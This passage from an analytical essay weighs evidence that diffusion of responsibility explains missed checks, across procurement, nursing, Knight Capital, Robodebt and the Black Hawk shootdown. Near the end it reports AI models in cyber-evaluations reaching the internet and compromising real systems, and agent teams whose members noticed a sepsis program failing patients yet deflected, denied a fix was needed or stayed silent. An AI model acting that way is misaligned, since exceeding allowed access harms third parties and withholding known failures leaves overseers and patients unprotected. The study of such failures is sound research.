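Developers may also fail to check for ordinary reasons that could hold back even someone who felt fully responsible. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) used 16 interviews and a survey of 86 practitioners to study people who build software around AI models that others have trained. These developers were generally well aware of how AI can fail, but often checked too little when choosing a model. Their main difficulty was a lack of guidance from policies and regulations, compounded by poor documentation and gaps in their own knowledge.

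The idea that AI supply chains diffuse responsibility has spread faster than evidence for it has accumulated. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites Widder and Nafus's interviews as support. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) argues that divided control creates a "nobody's fault" environment, but does not measure how people behave in one. A review of the field, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), found that researchers had paid supply chains relatively little attention. It also notes that each party often lacks access to the others' data and knowledge, which would make checking difficult however responsible people felt.

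Developers disagree about their responsibility for AI systems. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), one person described these systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits" that diffused responsibility, while some developers urged their peers to accept responsibility.

The interviews are fairly good evidence that many developers think their responsibility ends with their own part of a system. They are weak evidence about why, because they cannot show whether the translation engineer would have tested for bias if he had known that no client would.

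### When colleagues know the same thing

Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *The voice bystander effect*, proposed that employees hold back from telling managers about a problem when they think their colleagues know about it too. They expected this especially when those colleagues got on well with the managers and so could easily raise the problem themselves. Similarly, the five-year-olds in the bystander experiment helped less only when the other children were able to help.

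Maryland Smith Research (2019), a publication of the University of Maryland's business school, summarizes the three studies. The first surveyed 132 employees of a large electronics company and their managers, and found that employees were less willing to speak up about problems they saw as open secrets. The other two were experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. In all three, the results held after the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would make a difference.

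These controls matter because fear and a sense of futility are the most obvious reasons for silence at work. The survey alone could not establish the cause. The experiments strengthen the case, although the working adults were responding only to an imagined situation. The pattern could also arise without anyone feeling less responsible, since an employee may reasonably think her manager has already heard.

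A manager needs only one person to speak up, so problems do not necessarily stay hidden when each employee is less likely to report them. If an employee who alone knows about a problem would report it half the time, the manager is less likely to hear about it from two employees who both know only if each one's chance of reporting it falls below about 29%.

The effect could explain why a fault stays in the benefits software after several caseworkers notice strange flags and each assumes that someone else has told the director. It does not explain why nobody looked for the fault in the first place.

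### Buyers and what a vendor's assurance covers

There seems to be no experiment on whether procurement officers test a system less when they believe someone else has tested it. The best available evidence comes from two studies of US local government, by research teams that shared several members.

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven cities. Four of them evaluated AI systems themselves. Seven thought vendors should monitor performance and carry out audits, but vendors often provided no evaluation after a system went into use. One city that had bought a gunshot detection system received neither results nor advice on how to measure its performance, so the staff had to work out their own measures.

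However, thinking that the vendor *should* do a test is different from believing that the vendor has done it. Some of the seven may have known that there had been no audit. Their answers show a disagreement about who is responsible for testing, which could leave a system untested even if nobody mistakenly believes that someone else has tested it.

The interviews' closest evidence that people believed someone else had checked a system comes from the cities' ordinary software reviews. These covered matters such as security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. Reviewers did not typically ask whether the software worked or whether the city's data differed from the data used to develop it, and they often assumed that the vendor had programmed it correctly. Even a correctly programmed model may work well in one city and fail in another, so that assumption is less safe for a model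 than for a word processor.

Some cities involve many people in a purchase without having any of them test the system. In one, ten employees separately scored each vendor's proposal on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They then met to choose three vendors to give demonstrations. Scoring separately should keep the evaluators from simply following one another, but all ten were reading what the vendor had written, so none of them could find a fault that the proposal did not reveal.

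Cities often could not test a system before buying it, because the vendor kept it behind a paywall until they signed a contract. Cities could also buy AI without a full review. In some cities, an employee could buy a cheap tool with a government payment card, and the technology department might not hear about it until later. A city could also adopt a contract that another government had already negotiated. The buyer might easily assume that the other government had tested the system, although the interviews do not show how often buyers assume this.

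People missed other checks because they lacked the skill or authority to make them. A procurement specialist who did not know the risks of AI said that if she could not protect the city from them, "then I'm not doing my job." She evidently felt responsible but did not know what to look for. A privacy specialist said that her department asked vendors for a statistic on how well their models fitted the data, but could not tell whether the answer was good.

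An official in another city had the knowledge and authority to refuse a system, and she did so when a vendor told her that basic performance information was proprietary. Her city required an AI review before any purchase, whereas reviewers in some other cities could not block a purchase.

Vendors often give buyers little evidence of how well their AI systems perform. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed copies of a 23-question form that American governments use to ask vendors about their AI systems, and interviewed 19 people who complete or use the form. In 21 of the forms, vendors reported no performance results, though 18 of those 21 mentioned some measure of performance without giving a number. Vendors who did report scores typically described the test data only as internal or proprietary. One, for example, reported 90% accuracy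 "based on internal testing".

Some vendors used the form to mark the limits of their responsibility, stressing that performance depended on the buyer's data and use of the system. A procurement officer who read such a statement carefully would learn that she was responsible for testing the system locally. Another vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". If the reviewers are the agency's own caseworkers, they may in turn be relying on the vendor.

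The GovAI Coalition, the group of public bodies that created the form, also reviews the answers, but mainly for completeness. A buyer who heard only that the coalition had reviewed a system's form could think it had checked the system. Many vendors themselves build on models from larger companies and cannot find out what data went into those models.

Kuehnert and colleagues found that the forms worked better as the start of a conversation. A vague answer can prompt an official to ask what the vendor tested.

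The two studies are good evidence that vendors' assurances leave a lot untested or unexplained, and that buyers disagree about who is responsible for the rest. They are weak evidence for diffusion of responsibility, because interviews can show whose job an official thinks a test is, but not what she would have done without a vendor to rely on. The interview study also covered mostly large cities, which the researchers reached through personal contacts. Smaller cities with fewer specialists may test less for reasons unrelated to shared responsibility.

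### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals commonly require two nurses to verify the patient and the medicine before giving certain high-risk drugs. This is meant to provide human redundancy, but the systematic review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that practice ranges from two independent checks to "primed" confirmation. In a primed check, for example, one nurse may read out the dose she has calculated and the other agree with it. The hospital's records may not show which kind of check took place.

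Few studies have measured how often the second check is independent. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes a systematic review that found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies that compared the two had not defined independent checking or measured how often nurses did it.

The lack of a clear benefit could mean that a second nurse adds little, or that she would add a lot but rarely checks independently. Suppose an independent second check catches 70% of the errors the first nurse missed, a primed check catches none, and one check in ten is independent. The second nurse then catches only 7% of those errors, an effect that a study could easily fail to detect.

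*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* identified 29 errors in ordering or preparing a drug that staff could still have caught at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses went over the step that was wrong during the check and still did not notice the error.

In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a training exercise with deliberate errors, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. The most common item was checking the dose, which 48% did. Yet the same people spotted or avoided a median of six of the eight errors and hazards, so they were not careless in general. Neither simulation compared people working alone with people working in pairs, so neither can show that a colleague's presence made anyone less careful.

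Some studies of real hospitals favour double-checking. In the intensive-care study, it reduced the risk of omitted doses by 30%. In *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists*, a web survey of eight teaching hospitals in Ethiopia, anaesthetists who did not always double-check their drugs had about 3.5 times the risk of errors. But double-checking here seems to include rechecking one's own work, so the result doesn't show the effect of adding a second person. Using drugs prepared by another anaesthetist was also a risk factor, possibly because of misplaced trust in the colleague. The survey also cites a randomized trial in the United States in which double-checked doses had a lower risk of error.

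An Italian survey of 89 units for newborns, *Medical error in neonatal units*, is harder to interpret. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double check did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. If double-checking prevented errors, the units that did none should have reported frequent errors most often. The units may differ in how many of their errors they report, or in how sick their patients are.

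The review of nurses' adherence lists barriers to double-checking such as interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Any of these could stop even a nurse who felt fully responsible. Another barrier is the belief that the check is unnecessary, which might come from trust in a colleague but could equally come from familiarity with the drug.

The hospital studies provide strong evidence that a rule requiring two people to check often does not produce two proper checks. They provide little evidence about diffusion of responsibility, and they are only indirectly relevant to the caseworker, who checks a computer's output rather than a colleague's dose. But nurses' checks are often incomplete even though nurses have an assigned duty, the relevant training and a partner they can talk to, so a rule telling the caseworker to open payslips would probably not be enough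 on its own.

### How these jobs differ from the laboratory

The table compares the students in the seizure experiment with three groups of workers on four factors that could affect whether someone acts.

| | Students who heard the seizure | Meta engineers on a team review | City procurement staff | Nurses who double-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do they know who else is involved? | How many people, but not who they are | Yes, their teammates | They know the vendor, but often not what it tested | Yes, the other nurse |
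| Do they act at the same time or in sequence? | At the same time | At the same time, until someone starts | In sequence, after the vendor | Together, or one soon after the other |
| Can others trace inaction to them? | It seemed not | Not easily, unless the review names them | Sometimes, but some purchases escape notice | Records may show a check, but not how careful it was |
| Is the fault visible? | Yes, they could hear it | The request is visible, but a bug may not be | Usually not without a test | Often, if they look |

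The Meta engineers resemble the students most closely, because several people receive the same request at about the same time and any of them can respond. Unlike the students, the engineers know one another, which Fischer and colleagues found to weaken the bystander effect. This could be one reason the delay was smaller at Meta than in the laboratory.

Buyers resemble the students least. They act after the vendor, and usually can't see a fault unless someone runs a test. The sequential-checking experiments, in which people did less only when they could see a reliable partner's results, are a better guide to their work. Buyers fall somewhere between the people who could see those results and the people who couldn't, because they see the vendor's assurance but seldom the results behind it. If they skip a test because they trust the assurance, they are relying on the vendor rather than diffusing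 responsibility.

Tracing inaction to a person has the most experimental support. People in the simulated control room checked more when they expected feedback on their own performance, and reviews at Meta went faster when they had a named reviewer. But what the records show also matters. A hospital's records can show that two nurses signed for a drug, but both nurses can sign without an independent check. A record of what the second nurse calculated before she saw the first nurse's answer would be harder to produce without doing the work.

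In nearly all of this work, problems are harder to see than the emergencies in the classic experiments. To notice one, a nurse has to read the label, a reviewer has to study the code, and a buyer may have to pay for a test.

A government could run an experiment like Meta's in procurement. It could name one official as the tester for a random half of its software purchases, leave the other half to the usual departments, and count how many systems each group tested on local data before launch. To separate diffusion from reliance, it would also have to ask the officials beforehand what they thought the vendor had already done.

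## Documented failures tested against the explanation

The four cases below bear on the fifth premise of the diffusion argument, that diffusion accounts for the missed checks in real failures. Nobody can rerun a real failure with fewer people to see whether somebody would have checked, but investigators can read what people wrote before they knew the outcome and question witnesses under oath. Official bodies have examined three of the cases in detail. Nearly all the evidence for the fourth, a set of AI tests that came to light in the summer of 2026, comes from the companies involved.

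### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, an international force patrolled a no-fly zone over northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the zone, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, and the crew of an AWACS radar aircraft was controlling both flights. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (Leveson, Allen and Storey) cites an official's count of more than 130 mistakes behind the accident.

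The helicopters entered the zone about an hour before the fighters. They reported to the AWACS's enroute controller, who handled aircraft flying to and from the zone. They landed at a nearby town, then took off for a city much deeper in the zone. As they flew into mountains, their radar signal faded, and the symbol that marked them as helicopters disappeared from the controllers' screens.

Almost everyone involved had told the F-15 pilots that there were no friendly helicopters in the zone. Two minutes after entering the zone, the lead pilot picked up a slow, low-flying aircraft and reported it to the AWACS, whose controllers replied that they had no contact there. When he called again, the enroute controller confirmed a radar return at that spot but did not mention that it might be friendly. Electronic checks failed to identify the helicopters as friendly. The pilot flew past, mistook them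 for Iraqi helicopters and announced he was about to attack. He and his wingman each shot one down.

Several people could have prevented this. Going by the account of Leveson and colleagues, they seem to have believed the following.

| | What the person seems to have believed | What the person could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Enroute controller | The helicopters were staying near the edge of the zone | Look up the code name they had given for their destination |
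| Senior director of the controllers | The helicopters had landed somewhere | Answer a colleague's query about their missing symbol |
| Surveillance crew | Unknown aircraft inside the zone were the other controllers' job | Track and identify them |
| Lead pilot | The helicopters were Iraqi, and his wingman agreed | Fly past again, or wait for clearance to fire |
| Wingman | His leader had identified them, though he himself had not | Say that he had not identified them |
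| Commander of the whole operation | Every squadron received the helicopters' flight schedule | Ask the F-15 squadron |

Snook (2000), in *Friendly Fire*, explains the accident at several levels, from individuals upwards. At the group level, Snook argues that the AWACS crew did not intervene because it was a weak team and its responsibility was diffuse, which he sums up in the heading "When Everyone's Responsible No One Is". On this view, the crew looked like a good example of human redundancy because many trained people were watching the same airspace, but each could leave the watching to the others.

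Leveson and colleagues put more weight on how the operation was organized. Duties overlapped, and nobody had written procedures for handling helicopters in the zone. The enroute controller was supposed to hand aircraft over to a second controller when they entered the zone, but crews had stopped doing this for helicopters, which usually stayed close to the border for a short time. So the second controller did not know that the Black Hawks were there. Snook attributes the missing handover to a broken computer terminal, which disrupted communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues object that controllers normally skipped the handover even when sitting side by side.

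The dispute over unknown aircraft comes closest to the pattern in which everyone thinks somebody else is checking. The surveillance crew told investigators that their responsibility ended at the 36th parallel, the southern edge of the zone, and that the other controllers tracked everything north of it. The other controllers suggested that surveillance was responsible for unknown aircraft everywhere, which was also the rule in Air Force regulations.

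But people diffuse responsibility for a task they believe they share, and the surveillance crew said this task was not theirs. If they were sincere, they had misunderstood an assigned duty, and someone could have corrected this before take-off by asking who tracked what. They may not have been sincere, since crew members faced the threat of court martial and each group's answer moved the blame to the other. Leveson and colleagues conclude that this threat makes it impossible to determine exactly what the problem was.

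The surveillance officer did not behave much like a passive bystander either. When the helicopter symbol was floating on the screen, unattached to any aircraft, the officer put an arrow on the senior director's display to ask about it. The director, who could have followed it up, did not respond, and the arrow vanished automatically after 60 seconds.

Snook's explanation is most persuasive when applied to the supervisors. The AWACS crew was working together for the first time. It had attended one of two required simulator sessions, and that session was missing some crew members and used out-of-date maps. Commanders knew that new crews might be unfamiliar with local practice, so they sent experienced staff to supervise each crew's first flight. During this flight, one supervisor was taking a break in the galley and the other was in the rest area, where he read and napped.

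It is hard to imagine either of them doing this if he had been the only person aboard who could track aircraft, which is what diffusion predicts. But other explanations are possible. All but one of the controllers had served in the zone before, so the supervisors had some grounds to trust them. The commanders had also not properly specified how the supervisors should instruct a new crew, and a supervisor who thinks his job is to answer questions may feel free to rest until somebody asks one.

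The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Iraqi, and the wingman answered "tally two". The leader took this as a yes, but the wingman later testified that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. The leader was relying on a check that had not taken place, and the wingman fired without making one. Both pilots were also in a hurry, because F-16 fighters were due to arrive soon and their pilots might have got the credit for shooting down an enemy aircraft.

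The commander's mistake also came from trust. He flew with an F-16 squadron and saw the helicopters' schedule at its briefings, so he assumed that all the squadrons received it. But the head of that squadron had made a special effort to get the schedule, because F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters.

Leveson and colleagues' account fits more of these failures than Snook's does. The enroute controller kept the helicopters under his own control rather than leaving them to somebody else, but he was wrong about where they were. Extra controllers would probably have made the same mistake, because the symbol would have been missing from their screens too. Diffusion is still a plausible contributing cause of the supervisors' failures, and perhaps of those in the division of work between surveillance and the rest of the crew.

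### The eighth server at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million unintended trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The main record is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission settlement order, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

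The fault was in a router, a program that divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending the smaller orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program but did not retest Power Peg.

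In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August, orders that carried the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg sent small orders continuously because the counter no longer stopped it.

A second technician could have found the mistake by looking at the eighth server. Knight did not assign anyone to do this, and no written procedure for this router required it, although other groups at the firm had written procedures for deploying code. The settlement order does not record whether the technician, or anyone else, assumed that a colleague would look. The explanation that best fits the deployment is that nobody was responsible for checking it. The technician worked alone, so he had nobody to share the check with.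 Even a second technician who loafed as much as people did in the simulated control room would probably have found the missing code.

The warnings on the morning of 1 August look more like a bystander experiment. From about 8:01, Knight's systems sent a group of staff emails that mentioned the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The group received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them.

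Knight Capital's failure to act on the emails was mainly a lapse in noticing, the first of the five steps that Latané and Darley described. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and the staff who received them generally did not read them when they arrived. There is no evidence that anyone at Knight read the emails, understood them and left the problem to the other recipients.

Diffusion could still have affected who opened the emails at Knight, as it may have slowed team reviews at Meta. But Meta's engineers knew that each request needed an answer, while Knight's staff had little reason to think these emails did. One test would be to find similar automated messages that went to a single employee. If that employee ignored them too, the size of the group was not the problem.

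Once the market opened, people did take responsibility, but they did not know what to do. Senior staff saw a large position building up, and the technology team tried to find the cause while the system kept trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made things worse because those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

Knight's annual reviews are a better place to look for diffusion of responsibility. An SEC rule required brokers to review their risk controls regularly and their chief executives to certify the controls each year. At Knight, one group of staff carried out reviews, a senior member of the relevant business unit approved them, and a compliance analyst looked over the work twice a year. Eight senior employees signed statements before the chief executive certified the controls in March 2012.

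None of these reviews considered whether the router might malfunction or whether unused code on the servers was dangerous. Staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that the controls existed. Because of a drafting error, the certification stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The eight employees had signed a report with a similar error, and the chief executive did not notice it.

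With that many signatures, each signatory might easily have assumed that somebody else had examined the details. The SEC found that all of them sincerely believed Knight was complying, but that does not show whether they felt less responsible because others were signing or trusted the people who had done the reviews. They also relied on a written description of Knight's systems that was partly wrong and left out some systems, which more signatures would not have added.

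### What two departments supposed about Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same sort of mistake as the software in the invented benefits case. It divided a benefit recipient's annual pay, as recorded by the tax office, evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. Anyone who could not show that the averaged figure was wrong received a demand for repayment. The scheme began in 2015, and the government eventually cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and refunded the money it had collected.

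The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) held public hearings and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. That agency published its findings in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), after interviews and private hearings with more than 40 witnesses.

Two departments could have stopped the scheme on legal grounds. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy. According to the legal magazine LSJ, DHS did not identify the law as an obstacle in a June 2014 document that set out the idea. DSS separately asked its lawyers, who advised in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation".

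Cameron Brown, a former DSS director, told the Royal Commission that the advice was "as definitive as I've ever seen". But the broadcaster SBS reported that a later review by a DSS lawyer found no evidence that the department had shared it with DHS before the scheme began.

*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an email of January 2015 in which DSS told DHS that it did not support the proposal because it was probably unlawful. DHS therefore knew DSS's conclusion, even if it did not have the document. Without that email, the case would closely resemble the invented one, with each department relying on the other.

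As early as 2014, Tenille Collins, an assistant director at DHS, had reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing it with "policy, legal or external stakeholders". Jason Ryman, a director, shared these reservations but felt he had too little time to hold the proposal back. Time pressure would have affected him even if he had been the only person involved.

DHS asked for legal advice three times in 2015, but SBS reports that it never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful. Staff might have left the question out because they regarded the law as DSS's concern, which would be diffusion of responsibility. But they probably did not believe that DSS had cleared the scheme, because DSS had told their department the opposite. Staff may also have avoided the question because they did not want the answer in writing. The requests alone do not show which explanation is correct.

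In March 2015, a Cabinet committee approved the scheme based on a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. The Royal Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager who played a central part in drafting it, knew about both. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that he had intentionally misled DSS officers while the proposal was being prepared, and that this was serious corrupt conduct. To the extent that he succeeded, any DSS officers who stopped objecting did so because they were misinformed rather than because they felt less responsible.

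Two inquiries disagreed about how much Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, could reasonably take on trust from officials. In a chapter that was originally confidential, the Royal Commission wrote that he had failed in his duty to ensure that Cabinet knew what the proposal entailed and that it was lawful. The anti-corruption commission did not accept that he should have realised the proposal was misleading, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026), which quotes both findings and strongly objects to the second.

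By January 2017 the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, was looking into it. DSS gave the Ombudsman its 2014 advice and newer advice that supported averaging. It explained the contradiction by saying that DHS had revised the plan after DSS raised concerns in 2015, so DSS no longer thought new legislation was necessary.

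This is a version of "we thought the other department had dealt with it". The Royal Commission found that the claim was false and that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, knew it. It also found that she took part in a deliberate decision to withhold the instructions for the 2014 advice, and that those instructions would have exposed the falsehood. The National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed that she had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and again found serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four people of corruption, including one who, according to the Royal Commission, had also knowingly misled the Ombudsman.

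In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the Robodebt scheme was operating consistently with the law. The scheme continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. The Ombudsman's investigation was a second check by an outsider with no stake in the scheme, but it failed because information was concealed from the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended giving the Ombudsman stronger powers to obtain information and making department heads legally responsible for assisting investigations.

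No single explanation fits all of the departments' own lawyers. In the same month as the Ombudsman's first meeting with DSS, a DHS lawyer named Gladman told a more senior colleague that the arguments for averaging were "weak". He urged the department to get advice from the government's central legal office, as InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports. *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024) places much of the responsibility on heads of legal divisions who did not pass on their staff's doubts, and on senior leaders who did not press for independent advice.

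In September 2017, DSS's legal team sought advice to justify averaging while others were questioning whether it was lawful, according to Neilson (2023) in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. People who ask for a justification have already chosen the answer they want, which is different from forgetting to check.

Other mistakes look more like honest assumptions. Some internal legal advice was based on the assumption that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income. The Royal Commission called this an "extraordinary assumption", in a passage quoted by the campaign site Self-Employed Australia. The Commission added that the need for strong evidence before charging a penalty "seems not to have crossed anyone's mind". If the question did not occur to anyone, nobody could have been leaving it to a colleague.

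One official's evidence is harder to classify. The department had received legal advice about a recipient's Federal Court case, which said that averaging was unlawful. The official told the Royal Commission he had thought the advice applied only to that case. Counsel replied that the provisions it dealt with applied to every recipient, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). The official may have misread the advice, or he may have preferred a narrow reading because it allowed the scheme to continue.

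The recommendations also show which duties were missing or too weak. The Royal Commission recommended that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that point. It also recommended that the two departments' agreement require them to consult each other and disclose legal advice where their work overlaps. A lawyer's doubts could previously remain in a draft that nobody had to act on, so the Commission recommended that DSS either finalize draft legal advice within three months or record why it had not.

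In Robodebt, gaps in assigned duties help to explain why the legal question stayed unsettled in 2014 and 2015, and the findings of concealment explain much of what followed. Diffusion of responsibility may have made some officials slower to ask about legality. But it is hard to describe the failure as a check nobody made, because lawyers in both departments had examined averaging and found it doubtful or unlawful.

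### Who was to confirm that the AI tests were offline

AI companies use exercises in simulated networks to test how well their models can attack computer systems. Irregular, an outside contractor, built and helped run some of these exercises for several companies. In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models in Irregular's tests had reached the internet and gained access to real organizations' systems. A separate set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute differs because, according to OpenAI, the institute had deliberately switched on internet access.

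The first disclosure was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access. This was false "due to a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and neither company knew about the misconfiguration until Anthropic reviewed its records in late July. Anthropic wrote that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It did not say which company was supposed to do the checking.

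Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* does not state it either. Irregular wrote that internet access was "unintentionally made available", and that it planned a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and agreeing on it with customers. It added that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. A customer therefore could not assume that every test was offline, and the two companies could have had different setups in mind. Neither has published the contract or messages that would show whether they had.

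The other companies attributed the error to the contractor. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Meta said that Irregular had incorrectly allowed the model to access the internet. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the tests were "intended to be isolated from the internet" but that a misconfiguration had connected them. Even if Irregular misconfigured the tests, a customer might still have been responsible for confirming that they were cut off from the internet.

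Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) to say that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected.

A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a fuller account of Anthropic's own part. Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several, including a process for verifying that an environment was sealed. It now verifies the configuration before every evaluation and asks outside testers to do the same. The post still does not explain whether anyone was previously responsible for this check.

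The lapse does not seem to reflect a lack of skill. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), an outside security expert calls keeping models off the internet during tests a matter of "basic control measures". Anthropic found suspicious records the day it began looking and had identified three incidents by the next day. Noticing the problem from the records alone was harder. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late in a long run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026.

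At least three explanations fit what the companies have published. Anthropic may have reasonably relied on Irregular, a specialist contractor, to seal its own test environment. The two companies may have failed to assign anyone to check that it was sealed, which would fit the words "misunderstanding" and "clearer process". Or each company may have known that it shared the job and done less as a result. The contract and any emails from before July could distinguish between these explanations. If the contract made Irregular responsible for the check and Anthropic's staff had read it, reliance would best explain Anthropic's part. If both companies had the duty in writing and neither carried it out, diffusion of responsibility would be much more plausible.

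Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible way to prevent a repeat, since it gives each company a reason to check regardless of what the other does. But it only covers future conduct and doesn't settle who was supposed to check before.

### Hindsight, self-protection and the choice of cases

All of these records were written after the harm, when the missing check was obviously important. The SEC wrote in its order that a simple double-check of the deployment could have prevented Knight's losses. That is probably true, but before 1 August the missed server was one of many things that might have been wrong. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), written by a web operations engineer for Kitchen Soap, argues that the order cannot explain the accident. The SEC wrote the order to establish that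 Knight had broken a rule, which required listing the controls Knight lacked but not finding out how the deployment had looked to the technician.

The list of 130 mistakes behind the helicopter accident has the same weakness. Controllers had failed to hand over helicopters on many earlier flights, and nobody had counted this as a mistake because nothing went wrong. An investigator who examined an uneventful day as closely might also find dozens of errors. To show that a lapse caused the accident, an investigator would want evidence that it was less common on days without an accident.

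Witnesses also have reasons to protect themselves. The F-15 pilots faced possible charges of negligent homicide, and Leveson and colleagues note that their explanations right after the shootdown differed significantly from those they gave a week later. The lead pilot had forgotten to switch on his cockpit recording, so much of what he saw is known only from his testimony.

Self-protection could make diffusion look more common than it is. Someone who knew about a fault has a motive to say he thought others had dealt with it, because a misunderstanding is easier to forgive than concealment. DSS's explanation to the Ombudsman shows that officials can use this claim to mislead. Self-protection could also make diffusion look less common, if people who neglected a shared duty prefer to say it was never theirs, as the AWACS surveillance crew may have done.

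Legal rules can reduce the problem. Key admissions made to Australia's anti-corruption commission are not admissible in criminal proceedings, which is one reason the commission did not refer either official for prosecution. Witnesses with that protection may speak more freely, although they still have reputations to defend. The 2014 legal advice and the January 2015 email show more about what the departments knew than officials' recollections seven or eight years later.

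The choice of cases matters at least as much as the quality of the testimony. These four are well known because they did serious harm or involved prominent organizations, while shared checks that work rarely lead to an inquiry. For example, the head of the F-16 squadron obtained the helicopters' schedule without being told to, but this is on record only because a different squadron shot the helicopters down.

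Studying only large failures can make shared checking look worse than it is. Suppose 1,000 large systems and 1,000 small ones each contain a serious fault. Each large system has three independent checkers, each small one has a single checker, and each checker catches 70% of faults. About 27 of the large systems will fail, compared with about 300 of the small ones. If governments investigate only the large failures, each of the 27 inquiries will find three people who could have caught the fault and did not. The reports will make it seem that sharing the check was the problem, even though it prevented about nine-tenths of the failures that a single checker would have let through.

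## The same lapse in teams of AI agents

AI agents are language models that use tools, such as a file editor, to carry out a task in steps. Researchers can use them to make the comparison that real failures do not allow. They can give the same job to one agent or to a team, run each version dozens of times, change who has which duty, and read what the agents wrote. Differences in skill or pay cannot explain the results, because every team member is a copy of the model that works alone.

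### One agent and a team of nine

In the most detailed study of this kind, Srinivasan and colleagues asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents worked from 400 patient records, and the researchers scored each finished program on 100 others, 28 of which were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because that budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 patients, which meant missing at least half the cases.

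In one version, a single agent built the whole program. In the other, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each part to a coding agent. The coders shared their files and could run the program, but they could not message each other. The researchers ran each version about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

With Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five, the teams' programs detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so working as a team caused the difference. But the team version changed several things at once, including the number of agents, the division of the work and who received the original instructions.

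### Testing, discovering and fixing

The researchers had Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of every run to find out where the teams went wrong. It recorded whether any agent tested the whole program on real patient records, whether any agent discovered that the program was failing patients, and whether any agent tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did worse than single agents at all three steps. Agents that discovered a failure sometimes said another agent should fix it, argued that it did not need fixing, or carried on without mentioning it.

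Each team had nine agents that could have tested the program, yet teams tested it less often than one agent did alone. The third premise of the diffusion argument, that the loss of effort cancels the benefit of extra people, requires this kind of result. However, this was not redundancy, because the standard instructions made no agent responsible for the safety of the whole program. The single agent was building all of it, so testing the whole was a natural part of its job.

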